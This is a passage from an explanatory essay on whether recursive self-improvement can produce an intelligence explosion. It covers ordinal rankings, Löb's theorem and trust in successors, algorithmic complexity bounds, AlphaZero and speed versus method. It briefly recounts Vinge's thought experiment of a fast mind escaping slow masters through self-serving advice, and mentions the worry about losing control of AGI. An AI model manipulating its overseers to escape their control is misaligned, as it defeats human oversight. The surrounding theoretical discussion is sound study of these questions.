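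Two AGIs could avoid this limit by each writing half of a child's code and keeping it secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the child, but neither knows all its code, so the proof doesn't apply and the child may outrank them both. However, if a single AGI made both parents and can work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child must rank below that AGI. Alexander speculates that people worried about losing control of AGI might therefore want to limit how many different AGIs they build.

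Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, gave the theorem in full detail and drew a stronger conclusion. He wrote that it seems to "disprove, or at least severely limit" an intelligence explosion, though he already allowed for collaboration. He also pointed out that part of the result doesn't depend on accepting ordinals as a measure of intelligence. No infinite series of agents can exist in which each *totally endorses* the next, meaning that it knows the next agent's code and knows that the agent is truthful.

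### What the ordinal argument leaves open

Alexander says the child may be much faster than its parent and better at solving problems. It might even be so fast that the parent could never simulate it. So a line of AGIs could improve at every practical task while its ordinal scores fell, at least until the line ended.

A child can also learn after its creation, for instance by hearing from a mathematics professor that some large ordinal exists. Alexander answers that the child will have made only finitely many observations by any given time, and that we could tell the parent what they were. But this shows only that the parent outranks the child after being told, not that it did before.

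The assumption that the parent knows the child is truthful matters even more. Engineers release software that they have tested and believe to be reliable, but they rarely have a proof, and without that knowledge the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem even allows a parent to write a truthful child with a higher score, as long as the parent doesn't know that the child is truthful. For any agent X, some program p names the ordinal |X|, though X can't know that p is a notation. X could print a copy of itself with the added assumption that p is a notation. The assumption is true, so the child is truthful, and its score is higher than |X|.

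An AGI that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, but it can't know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would also know that it is truthful itself, and the logician William Reinhardt proved that an agent of this sort can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Researchers who study self-modifying AI have met a similar problem without using ordinals. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the *tiling agents* problem, in which an agent tries to make sure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals. The harder version is to build a trustworthy successor that is more intelligent than its maker.

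The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem. Let S be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules for proving things, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem, if S proves

"if S proves X, then X is true",

then S proves X.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent S can prove the quoted sentence only when it can already prove X, even though anyone who trusts S would accept the sentence for every X. If X is "0 = 1", the sentence amounts to the claim that S is consistent, since a system that proves 0 = 1 is inconsistent. So if S proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

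Suppose that an agent A acts only when it can prove in a formal system S that the action is safe. A is considering building a rover, B, that will cross a bridge only if B can prove in S that the bridge will hold. To prove that B will never cross a bridge that collapses, A needs to prove, for every bridge, that if S proves the bridge will hold, then it will hold. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for bridges that it could already prove would hold. A would therefore have to check all the bridges itself, which building B was meant to avoid.

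A could build a rover that reasons in a weaker system that A can prove is sound. But if each generation does the same, each reasons in a weaker system than the last, much as Alexander's scores fall from parent to child. This difficulty has been known as the *Löbian obstacle* since Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote about it in 2013. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the related research as a search for conditions under which agents can reason about their successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative.

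### Ways around the obstacle

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can use a proof to justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper also suggests a compromise in which the successor may think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

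A simpler arrangement is for B to send A its proof about each bridge. A can check the proof line by line without trusting B, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But B has to wait for A, which becomes a serious drawback if B is much faster.

Other replies question whether agents have to reason in this way. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three standard assumptions about belief: that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple "if … then" step, that when it believes something it also believes that it believes it, and that it believes everything its logic proves. If the logic also allows sentences that refer to themselves, these assumptions yield Löb's theorem, which makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this. Real agents, human or artificial,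 seldom satisfy all three assumptions.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that recent successes in AI have come from statistical learning rather than logic. An agent that proves things about the physical world still has to assume how likely various environments are, so its proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation that uses the same assumptions. On this view, A should estimate how often B will misjudge a bridge and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The obstacle would then matter mainly for designs that require proof, such as the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful.

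*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that no consistent system can fully certify a successor of this kind, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead. It concludes that such limits constrain self-improvement without making it impossible. However, small risks accepted at every step accumulate. If each successor has an independent 1 percent chance of being badly flawed, the chance that none of 100 successors is badly flawed is only about 37 percent.

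### Turing's sequence of theories

In 1939, in the same work that introduced oracles, Turing studied what happens when we repeatedly add the statement that Gödel's theorem says a theory can't prove. Start with a theory of ordinary arithmetic, T₀. Write Con(T₀) for the statement that T₀ is consistent, meaning that no proof in T₀ ends in 0 = 1. Then let

T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀)

T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁)

and in general Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ).

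If the axioms of T₀ are true, every statement added later is also true, so all the theories are consistent. Tₙ₊₁ proves everything Tₙ proves, and also Con(Tₙ), which Tₙ can't prove.

A Turing machine can list the theorems of any of these theories. It goes through every finite string of symbols, checks whether the string is a valid proof from the theory's axioms, and prints the last line if it is. One program can do this for every n, since it can write out Con(Tₙ) mechanically. A machine could therefore keep moving to the next theory by itself forever, proving more each time while staying at M2.

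Some of the new theorems answer halting questions. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in T₀ and stops if it finds one will run for ever, which T₁ can prove but T₀ can't. A machine that reports "this program never stops" only when it has found a proof will therefore settle more cases with T₁ than with T₀, and still more with T₂. It will never settle them all, because it is still an ordinary program.

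So a machine can rise without limit in a ranking by what it proves while staying in the same place in a ranking by what it can compute. It can even stay in the same place on an ordinal scale. For example, the standard ordinal measure of a theory's strength, which is close to Alexander's, gives ordinary arithmetic the same score with or without the statement that arithmetic is consistent. An argument that machines can't move up one of these rankings therefore doesn't show that they can't move up another. The extra theorems may have little practical use, though, since most everyday mathematics never needs a statement like Con(T₀).

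A machine in this sequence can build a better successor without being able to prove that the successor's theory is consistent. For example, a machine that reasons in T₀ can write the complete code for a machine that reasons in T₁. But it can't prove that T₁ is consistent, because that would also prove that T₀ is. Each later machine can prove that its predecessor's theory is consistent, as T₁ can for T₀.

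Turing continued this sequence of theories past the whole numbers. Combining T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on gives T_ω, and adding Con(T_ω) gives T_ω+1. He found that any true statement of the form "every whole number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test, has a proof in some version of T_ω+1. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, so if it is true, some version of T_ω+1 proves it.

This doesn't give us a way to settle the conjecture. The versions differ in the program that describes how the sequence reaches ω, and Turing's method builds the conjecture into that program. The program describes a genuine sequence only if the conjecture is true, so we would have to know that the conjecture is true before we could trust the proof. No program can pick out all the genuine descriptions, just as no program can produce the advice that Wiedermann's machines need.

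## Arguments that a program cannot write a more complex program

Löb's theorem limits what a machine can prove about its successor, but it doesn't stop the machine from building one. According to other arguments, the successor can't do more, or can't contain more information, than the program that wrote it.

### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the shortest of these arguments. With R for the program and X for the problem, it runs:

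1. Suppose that R can't solve X.
2. Suppose that R then rewrites its own code, and the new version solves X.
3. R did the rewriting, so the rewriting could be part of R's way of solving X.
4. So R could solve X after all, which contradicts line 1.

Yampolskiy concludes that no program can make a change that lets it solve a problem it couldn't solve before. The programmer Matt Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, had already listed a similar argument, that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

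Whether the proof works depends on what "can solve" means. If it means "could eventually solve, with unlimited time and any amount of rewriting", line 3 is correct, because R can do anything the new version does by first turning itself into the new version. But in that sense R already "can solve" everything its descendants will ever solve, so no later change could count as an improvement.

If "can solve" means "can solve now, in a reasonable time", line 3 fails. Suppose that R tries to factor a 40-digit number, the product of two 20-digit primes, by testing one divisor after another. It may need about 10²⁰ divisions, which would take around 3,000 years at a billion per second. Now suppose that R spends a month looking for better methods and rewrites itself to use the quadratic sieve, which factors numbers of this size in seconds. R can now factor the number in a day, which it couldn't do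 when it started. Even if we count the month as part of the time R took to factor this number, R can factor the next one of this size without spending another month.

A comment in the forum discussion *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the same reply, that a machine may only be able to build machines it could simulate, but the machine it builds can run much faster than the simulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* compares the idea that a creator must be as smart as its creation to the idea that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

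Yampolskiy calls his proof an attempt, and his paper leaves the question open. He expects the debate to continue until someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds a working example.

### Algorithmic complexity

Mahoney's list also includes a more precise claim, that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. The *algorithmic complexity* of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the object and then stops. For a universal machine U, the complexity of a string x is

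K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x},

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by no more than a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other.

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) shows by a counting argument that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description even 10 bits shorter than itself.

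Mahoney's claim is not quite true. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc. A machine prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and each copy does the same. The series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. So some machine in the series must print a machine more complex than itself.

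Complexity can therefore increase, but only very slowly. Let P₁ be a program that prints P₂, which prints P₃, and so on, with no input from outside. Anyone can reproduce Pₙ from three things:

- the shortest description of P₁;
- the number n;
- a fixed routine that runs P₁, then runs the program it prints, and continues until it reaches the nth program.

If c is the length of the routine, then

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c.

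Writing the generation number n in binary takes about log₂ n bits. The description must also show where the number ends, and a standard code that does this uses at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits in total. The table shows how much complexity the generation number can add, apart from the constant.

| Generation | Bits to write n in binary | Bits if the code also marks where n ends |
|---|---|---|
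| 1,000 | 10 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 30 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 41 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 333 | 350 |

So a million generations of rewriting add roughly 20 to 30 bits plus the constant. For comparison, a four-letter word takes 32 bits in a plain-text file. This holds no matter how long each program runs, how ingenious it is, or whether it replaces every line of its predecessor's code, because "the program that P₁ leads to after a million generations" is still a complete description of the final program.

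*Complexity and Intelligence* applies this to a simulated evolutionary contest among 10⁴⁴ organisms. The winner might have intricate biology, but it is no more complex in this sense than the code for the contest and the rule for choosing the winner. If somebody outside the simulation made a few million random changes to it, complexity would rise sharply, because a full description would have to list them.

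Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, use algorithmic complexity to argue that an agent with a fixed architecture and starting state can't be the source of open-ended intelligence. They add that connecting finitely many such agents doesn't remove the limit, and propose that the agents need a lasting external memory. By the derivation above, the memory would help only if it held something the agents hadn't computed from their own starting states.

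### Mahoney's model of a self-improving program

Mahoney also tried to define self-improvement exactly, in a 2008 draft paper that Yampolskiy summarises. In Mahoney's model, a goal G gives every possible output a score. P(t) is the output of a program P given the number t as input and t steps to run, or 0 if P hasn't finished by then. P has the goal G if extra time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. For a program Q to improve on P, both must have the goal G and, among other conditions, Q must score higher than P for some t.

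The special input −1 tells a program to write its successor. P₁ is a recursively self-improving program if each program in the series, given −1, outputs the next one, so that

Pₙ(−1) = Pₙ₊₁ for every n,

and each program improves on the one before. Mahoney proved that the complexity of Pₙ is then O(log n), meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log n. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

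Programs that improve in roughly this way are easy to write. Suppose the goal is to output as large a number as possible. P₁ outputs t, P₂ outputs 2t, P₃ outputs 3t, and each program writes its successor by adding one to the multiplier in its own code. Once t is large enough for the programs to finish the multiplication, each one scores higher than the last. The scores increase without limit, while the complexity of Pₙ increases only as fast as the complexity of n. The design is the same as de Blanc's machine, except that the model number now affects the output.

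This series is not what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which Mahoney called his example program rather trivial and agreed that his definition didn't separate a program that rewrites itself from any ordinary program that does better with more time. He suggested another test, under which self-improvement must not use outside information that was unavailable at the start. The improving agents must know what the goal is, how to compute it, and how to test whether they are getting closer to it. He thought computer-aided design of faster computers might qualify, but machine learning, human education and evolution would not.

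### Legg's theorem about predictors

Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that at least one useful ability requires high complexity, which makes the low complexity of Pₙ more important. The paper studies predictors, which are programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

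Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. For any predictor p, one can write a program that runs p and outputs the opposite of each prediction. If p predicts that the first digit is 0, the program outputs 1. It then gives p that 1 as input, gets a prediction for the second digit, and outputs the opposite again. The predictor is wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence. The program consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence is barely more complex than p. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity.

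We can combine this with the log n bound. If P₁ has a complexity of 10,000 bits, the millionth program in its series has a complexity of at most about 10,030 bits, plus a constant. By Legg's theorem, that program fails to learn some sequences whose complexity is much above 10,030 bits. A closed series of self-rewriting predictors therefore has a ceiling, which rises very slowly.

However, the ceiling only applies to learning *every* sequence up to some complexity. A predictor that always guesses 0 is extremely simple, but it learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, no matter how complex the beginning is. Legg also proves that one short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate reasonably fast, meaning that from some point on, the program takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth digit. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for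 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It then finds the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the digits seen so far, and predicts that program's next digit. Legg calls the sequences that require a complex predictor "practically impossible to compute".

So the obstacle to building a predictor for the patterns that machines are likely to meet is computing time, not complexity. After 100 digits, Legg's short predictor would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to guess the next one. A self-improving program could find far faster methods, and neither the log n bound nor Legg's theorem limits how much faster they can be.

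Legg's work leads to another limit, which resembles the Löbian obstacle. A consistent formal system that can express claims about what predictors learn can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity, once that complexity is high enough. If it could, a short program could search through the system's proofs and print the predictor it found, but a short program can't produce such a predictor. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems, and concludes that beyond some point people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

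### Information from outside

The log n bound assumes that the series receives no input. By the theorem that McCabe cites, a program's output can be at most as complex as the program and its input combined, plus a constant. McCabe thinks this makes the issue moot, because any real device receives very complex input. A three-megabyte photograph can contain 24 million bits, compared with about 30 from a million generations of rewriting. Mahoney estimated that 10⁷ bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn 10⁹ bits, so nearly everything that such a brain learns must come from outside its genes.

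The bound assumes a closed system, so it doesn't apply to a system that trains on text written by people or runs experiments. Mahoney can reply that such a system isn't improving itself in his sense, but then his theorem doesn't limit what machine learning can achieve.

This reply doesn't show that more information makes a system more capable. By Legg's theorem, a certain ability requires high complexity, but *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that the converse doesn't follow. Adding a file of random digits to a program makes it more complex but no better at anything.

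The essay also gives a reason to doubt that outside data can extend the mathematics a system can work out. A program with unlimited memory could list every experience it might have within some number of steps, along with its reactions, without becoming more complex. So if seeing a particular proof would convince the program, it could have found that proof without outside data. The program does need observation to learn which of many possible worlds it is in. In practice, observation also saves an impossible amount of searching, but this makes the program faster without extending what it could eventually work out.

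The reply also doesn't help a system that produces all its own data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes a training loop as closed when a family of models generates its own examples, evidence and evaluators without any independent check on correctness. A system in such a loop may treat self-consistency as correctness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the theory allows only bounded refinement without new outside resources, such as data, contact with an environment or computing power. But extra computing power adds no algorithmic complexity beyond the few bits needed to specify how long to run, so if it can make a system more capable, complexity is the wrong measure of capability.

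### Skill from computation alone

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, improved in this way. It learned without records of human games and, as Zhang, Chen and Peng (2018) note in *The Entropy of Artificial Intelligence and a Case Study of AlphaZero*, reached superhuman play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose settings are random. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would suggest on its own. The program plays against itself this way, then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from.

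Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe. Training also uses random choices, but these can come from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns one starting number into digits that look random. The rules, the algorithm and the starting number then determine every setting in the trained network, so its algorithmic complexity is low even though it contains millions of numbers. After a million training steps, its complexity exceeds that of the starting program by at most the same 20 to 30 bits plus a constant. Yet training turns a network that makes more or less random moves into one that can beat any human.

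Algorithmic complexity does not reflect this difference because, like a tier, it does not depend on running time. By this measure, even the program that plays perfect chess by trying every continuation is very simple. McCabe makes a similar point about hardware. A billion PCs can do far more work than one, but they are not vastly more complex, because describing them takes little more than a description of one PC and the number a billion.

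Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, *epiplexity*, which is roughly the amount of structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. In the Game of Life, for example, a few rules determine how cells on a grid live and die. An observer with unlimited computing power could just apply the rules, but a limited observer does better by learning the stable and moving patterns that emerge, such as the small travelling shapes called gliders. Computation can increase epiplexity, so a short program can produce more epiplexity than it started with. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity isn't a measure of skill either, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to its next task.

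AlphaZero shows that high skill doesn't need much added complexity, but it had an unusually good way to check its progress. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* observes that the rules of a game give self-play a stable external structure even if the program generates nearly all the games. A program's code may lack the facts needed to tell whether a new drug damages the liver. If so, the log n bound still matters, because running the program for longer can't supply them.

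AlphaZero also improved its network without changing its learning algorithm, which DeepMind's researchers had designed. The example therefore refutes the idea that a closed program can't become much more skilled, but it doesn't show that a program can keep inventing better ways to learn.

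## The case that improvement can stay within one tier

Chalmers's first reply to Bringsjord is that a system's tier doesn't determine how intelligent it is. If humans are within M2, so are mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and the difference between a mouse and Einstein is enormous. Chalmers sees no reason to think that any human is close to the top of M2, so AI+ and AI++ may fit inside it as well. (His other three replies concern whether brains or machines can get beyond M2.)

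The example still works if Bringsjord is right to put humans at M3, so it doesn't depend on assuming what he denies. Einstein and an ordinary person presumably belong to the same tier, whichever it is, and they differ in intelligence. To avoid this conclusion, Bringsjord would have to put Einstein in a higher tier than other people, or say that they don't really differ in intelligence. Chalmers thinks Bringsjord's notion of intelligence is so far from the ordinary one that his conclusion has no bearing on arguments that use the ordinary one.

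The reply removes a reason to believe that AI++ needs M3, but it doesn't establish how much room M2 has above Einstein. Chalmers claims only that Bringsjord has given no reason to think the room is small. People have already improved a little within their tier. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and nobody thinks human brains have moved to a new tier as a result. Chalmers calculates that 300 years of this would add 90 points, which might reach AI+ but would fall well short of AI++.

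### What "higher" means inside a tier

Bringsjord and his co-authors asked supporters of the singularity to explain the difference between human and superhuman intelligence in terms of the functions each can compute. Any two M2 machines can compute the same functions if they have unlimited time and memory, but they can differ a great deal in what they compute when time or memory is limited.

Lu writes an agent's expected performance as

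P(s, b, 𝒟, E),

where s is the agent's current state, b is its budget of computing time and other costs, 𝒟 is the mix of tasks it faces, and E is any outside help. P is a number from 0 to 1. One agent is then more capable than another, on a given mix of tasks, if it scores higher with the same budget and help, or gets the same score with less. It might solve more tasks by a deadline, make fewer errors, or learn from less data.

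Lu's test of simple learning programs involved both errors and data. Each program had to discover a hidden rule about strings of 0s and 1s. The rule's answer for a string depended on whether an odd number of certain positions held a 1. The strings had 8, 12 or 16 digits, and a program could ask a teacher for the answers to as many strings as there were digits in each string.

Programs that queried random strings were wrong on 18.7 percent of all strings, on average. Other programs queried only strings with a single 1, where the answer shows whether the rule uses that position, and made no errors. Both groups were ordinary programs and used the same algebra to work out the rule from the answers. A program that queried random strings until the answers determined the rule needed 13.6 answers on average, compared with 12 for the programs that queried strings with a single 1.

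Some tasks have a maximum score. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved completely, so no program will ever play it better than the best ones do now. Whether an agent can keep improving therefore depends partly on which tasks it is scored on.

That choice may seem arbitrary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Chalmers that any measure of intelligence people devise will reflect human concerns and distort what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so the conclusion would still matter a great deal. For an intelligence explosion, the most important task is designing AI systems, and P can measure performance on that task as well as on any other.

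### Two ways to find the shortest tour

Suppose a driver has to visit 20 cities and return to the start by the shortest route. The obvious program measures every order of the cities and keeps the shortest. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. At a billion orders a second, the program takes 77 years. A slightly better version fixes the starting city and ignores the direction of travel, which cuts the time to about two years.

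Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method in 1962. Suppose the driver has left home, passed through Lyon and Turin, and arrived in Milan. The best way to finish the trip doesn't depend on whether Lyon or Turin came first, so the program can keep the shorter of the two beginnings and discard every tour that starts with the other.

In symbols, let C(S, j) be the length of the shortest route that starts at home, visits every city in the set S, and ends at city j, which is one of the cities in S. If S contains more than one city, then

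C(S, j) = the smallest value of C(S without j, i) + d(i, j),

where i can be any other city in S and d(i, j) is the distance from i to j. The program works this out for every set of one city, then every set of two, and so on. Twenty cities have 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million. For each one there are at most 20 choices of the last city and 20 of the city before it, so the program needs at most 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or about 4.2 × 10⁸. This takes less than half a second.

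The table compares the two methods at a billion steps a second.

| Cities | Trying every order | Held–Karp method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| 15 | 22 minutes | 0.007 seconds |
| 20 | 77 years | 0.4 seconds |
| 25 | 490 million years | 21 seconds |
| 30 | 8 × 10¹⁵ years | 16 minutes |

Both programs are Turing-level and always find the shortest tour. The faster one uses far more memory, since it has to store about 32 billion route lengths for 30 cities. Its running time still slightly more than doubles with each extra city, and 60 cities would take over 130,000 years.

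Bringsjord and his co-authors said that a machine that could solve larger cases of impractically long problems would only be faster. In one sense this is true of the Held–Karp program, but it helps the driver more than a much faster processor would. If the driver can wait one day for an answer, trying every order can handle 16 cities, or 18 on a processor a thousand times faster. The Held–Karp method can handle 35 on the original processor, if there is enough memory.

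No fixed increase in processor speed can make up for the worse method, because the increase needed grows with the number of cities, from about 6 billion times for 20 cities to about 3 × 10²⁰ times for 30. So a machine that is "only faster" may have a quicker processor or a better method, and one that kept finding better methods would be improving in a way most people would call intelligent.

### Problems that always need more time

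In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that programs with enough extra time can solve problems that no program can solve without it, a result called the *time hierarchy theorem*. TIME(n²) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in at most a fixed multiple of n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The theorem implies that TIME(n³) contains everything in TIME(n²) and more, TIME(n⁴) more still, and TIME(2ⁿ) more than any of these.

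The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Let D be a program that works as follows:

1. D takes the text of a program P as its input, and n is the length of that text.
2. D runs P on P's own text, and gives up after n³ steps.
3. If P has answered yes or no by then, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers no.

D always finishes in about n³ steps, so the problem it solves is in TIME(n³). Suppose some program P solves the same problem in about n² steps. Running P inside D takes slightly longer than running P alone, but if P's text is long enough, D still reaches P's answer before reaching its step limit. If the text is too short, a programmer can pad it with comments. D then gives the opposite answer, so P and D disagree about P's own text, and P doesn't solve the problem.

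Unlike H, which the halting proof ruled out by contradiction, D exists, because it has more time than the programs it contradicts. D is an ordinary program that always stops, so the problem it solves is within M2. The same construction works for any time limit that a program can calculate, and it always produces a harder problem that is still within M2, so M2 has no hardest problem.

This gives supporters of the singularity the kind of difference in functions that Bringsjord demanded, provided the functions have a time limit. But it also restricts what ingenuity can achieve. No program can solve D's problem in n² steps, so a machine can solve it only with more time or a faster processor. There are better ways to find the shortest tour than trying every order of the cities, but the theorem guarantees that some problems have no such shortcut.

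In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh uses computational complexity to argue against runaway improvement. Even exponential growth in performance can't keep up with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than exponentially, and no amount of growth makes an undecidable problem decidable. He acknowledges that much of AI relies on shortcuts that work well on typical cases, but he expects that even a superhuman intelligence that settles for approximate answers will fail on some problems.

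Yampolskiy replies that a system doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. The time hierarchy theorem supports his second point, since it shows that there are always harder solvable problems. But it doesn't show that anyone would want to solve them, because the problem in its proof is constructed only so that faster programs can't solve it.

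### Whether speed counts as intelligence

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the name "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human's but much faster. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Five years of the prisoner's planning would take less than three minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner could escape by giving the masters advice that happened to set the prisoner free.

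"Strong superhumanity" would be more than this, though Vinge finds it hard to say precisely what. He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

Walsh adapts the example to argue that a dog that could think faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He is responding to the claim that computers will overtake people because electronic circuits are faster than brains and get faster every two years. He accepts that faster computers have helped AI learn more quickly and from more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he isn't convinced that a higher clock speed can replace them. His conclusion is narrower than Bringsjord's, because he expects machines to surpass human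 intelligence and doubts only that runaway exponential improvement will follow.

Yampolskiy answers that a dog might learn to play a decent game of chess with thousands of years of training, and that nobody has done the experiment. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and teachers have found ways to help people with learning disabilities do things others thought they couldn't. He responds to the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by pointing to some people who are missing most of their brain but have nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain structures are more flexible than they look. He also compares the dog to an old Intel 286 processor, which is too slow to recognise live speech but could if it ran faster.

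The comparison with the 286 supports Walsh's argument more than Yampolskiy's. A faster 286 can recognise speech only if somebody gives it a speech-recognition program, and the dog lacks the equivalent of that program. Training might supply it, but then the improvement would come from the training, and speed would only make it happen sooner. The dog would also need enough memory to retain thousands of years of lessons.

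Yampolskiy also points out that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster thinker would get a higher IQ. That is true, but it reflects how psychologists chose to design the tests. Elsewhere in his reply, he is closer to Walsh. He quotes his earlier view that more memory or faster processors improve a system's performance without making it better at improving itself. In that view, faster hardware generally just speeds a system up, and improving the process of improvement takes new algorithms.

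### Speed, memory and knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that AI will never be fundamentally more intelligent than people. He means that an AI couldn't have any type of thought that a human couldn't have, even in principle. He explained why in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Deutsch's argument about hardware starts from the claim that the brain is universal, meaning that it could run any program given enough time and memory. Hardware can therefore limit only its speed and memory, and people can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He gives the tour problem as an example of what a lack of speed can prevent, since many versions of it would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

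Deutsch argues that any special hardware in the brain, such as a part for mathematical insight, would be just another computer. It would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job. He is answering the objection that the brain may have such hardware, and that an alien or an AI might have kinds that humans lack.

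Once speed and memory are equal, the only remaining differences are in software, which for Deutsch includes everything a person knows. He rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that aliens might understand things humans can't, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made the right changes to its neurons, which is much the same idea as Vinge's rewired dog.

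Patel found the argument hard to reconcile with how much people differ. He cited a survey of adult literacy in which more than a fifth of Americans were at the lowest level and had trouble with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, but they might first have to absorb a whole culture of logic and mathematics. Patel then pointed out that identical twins' IQs are closely correlated even when the twins grow up in different families. Deutsch replied that adults might be responding to some trait in the children that researchers haven't thought to control for, but he could offer only hypothetical examples.

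Patel may well have the stronger argument here, but Chalmers's reply doesn't depend on who is right. A person who struggles with quantum computing isn't in a different tier, whether the difficulty comes from brain wiring or education.

Deutsch's universality can't be what makes people intelligent, because even a cheap phone is a universal machine if we ignore its limited memory. Yampolskiy reports that some experts regard human-level intelligence as a special threshold because, by the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever a universal machine can. On Deutsch's view, the difference between a 2010 phone that could barely hold a conversation and a person who could explain physics was nearly all in software, which he would readily agree can make an enormous difference.

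The opposing view is that a better algorithm makes a difference in kind. This is true of the tour problem in a definite sense, because no fixed increase in speed makes the worse method equal to the better one. It is also accurate to describe the Held–Karp method, as Deutsch would, as knowledge that a person can learn and, with enough paper, carry out.

If people can learn whatever a machine discovers and can use the same computers, they need never fall permanently behind. Patel doubts that anyone can expand the brain's speed and memory so easily. A person may also need years to learn a skill that a machine can load in a second and copy to a thousand others at once. Deutsch's argument implies at most that people could catch up, given enough time and equipment. An explosion requires only that machines get far ahead, and in his view they could do so in speed, memory and knowledge without leaving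 M2.

### Agents that rewrite their own improver

Lu's theorem shows that an agent cannot reach a higher tier by rewriting itself if it computes all its revisions with access to the same resources, A. This holds even if the agent can rewrite every part of itself, including the part that designs the improvements.

The proof resembles the argument about program E, which ran a whole series of designers. Lu treats the entire agent as data. A fixed simulator runs the current improver and records the new version of the agent. If the improver has replaced itself, the simulator runs the new one at the next step. The simulator doesn't need advance information about what the revisions will be or how many the agent will make.

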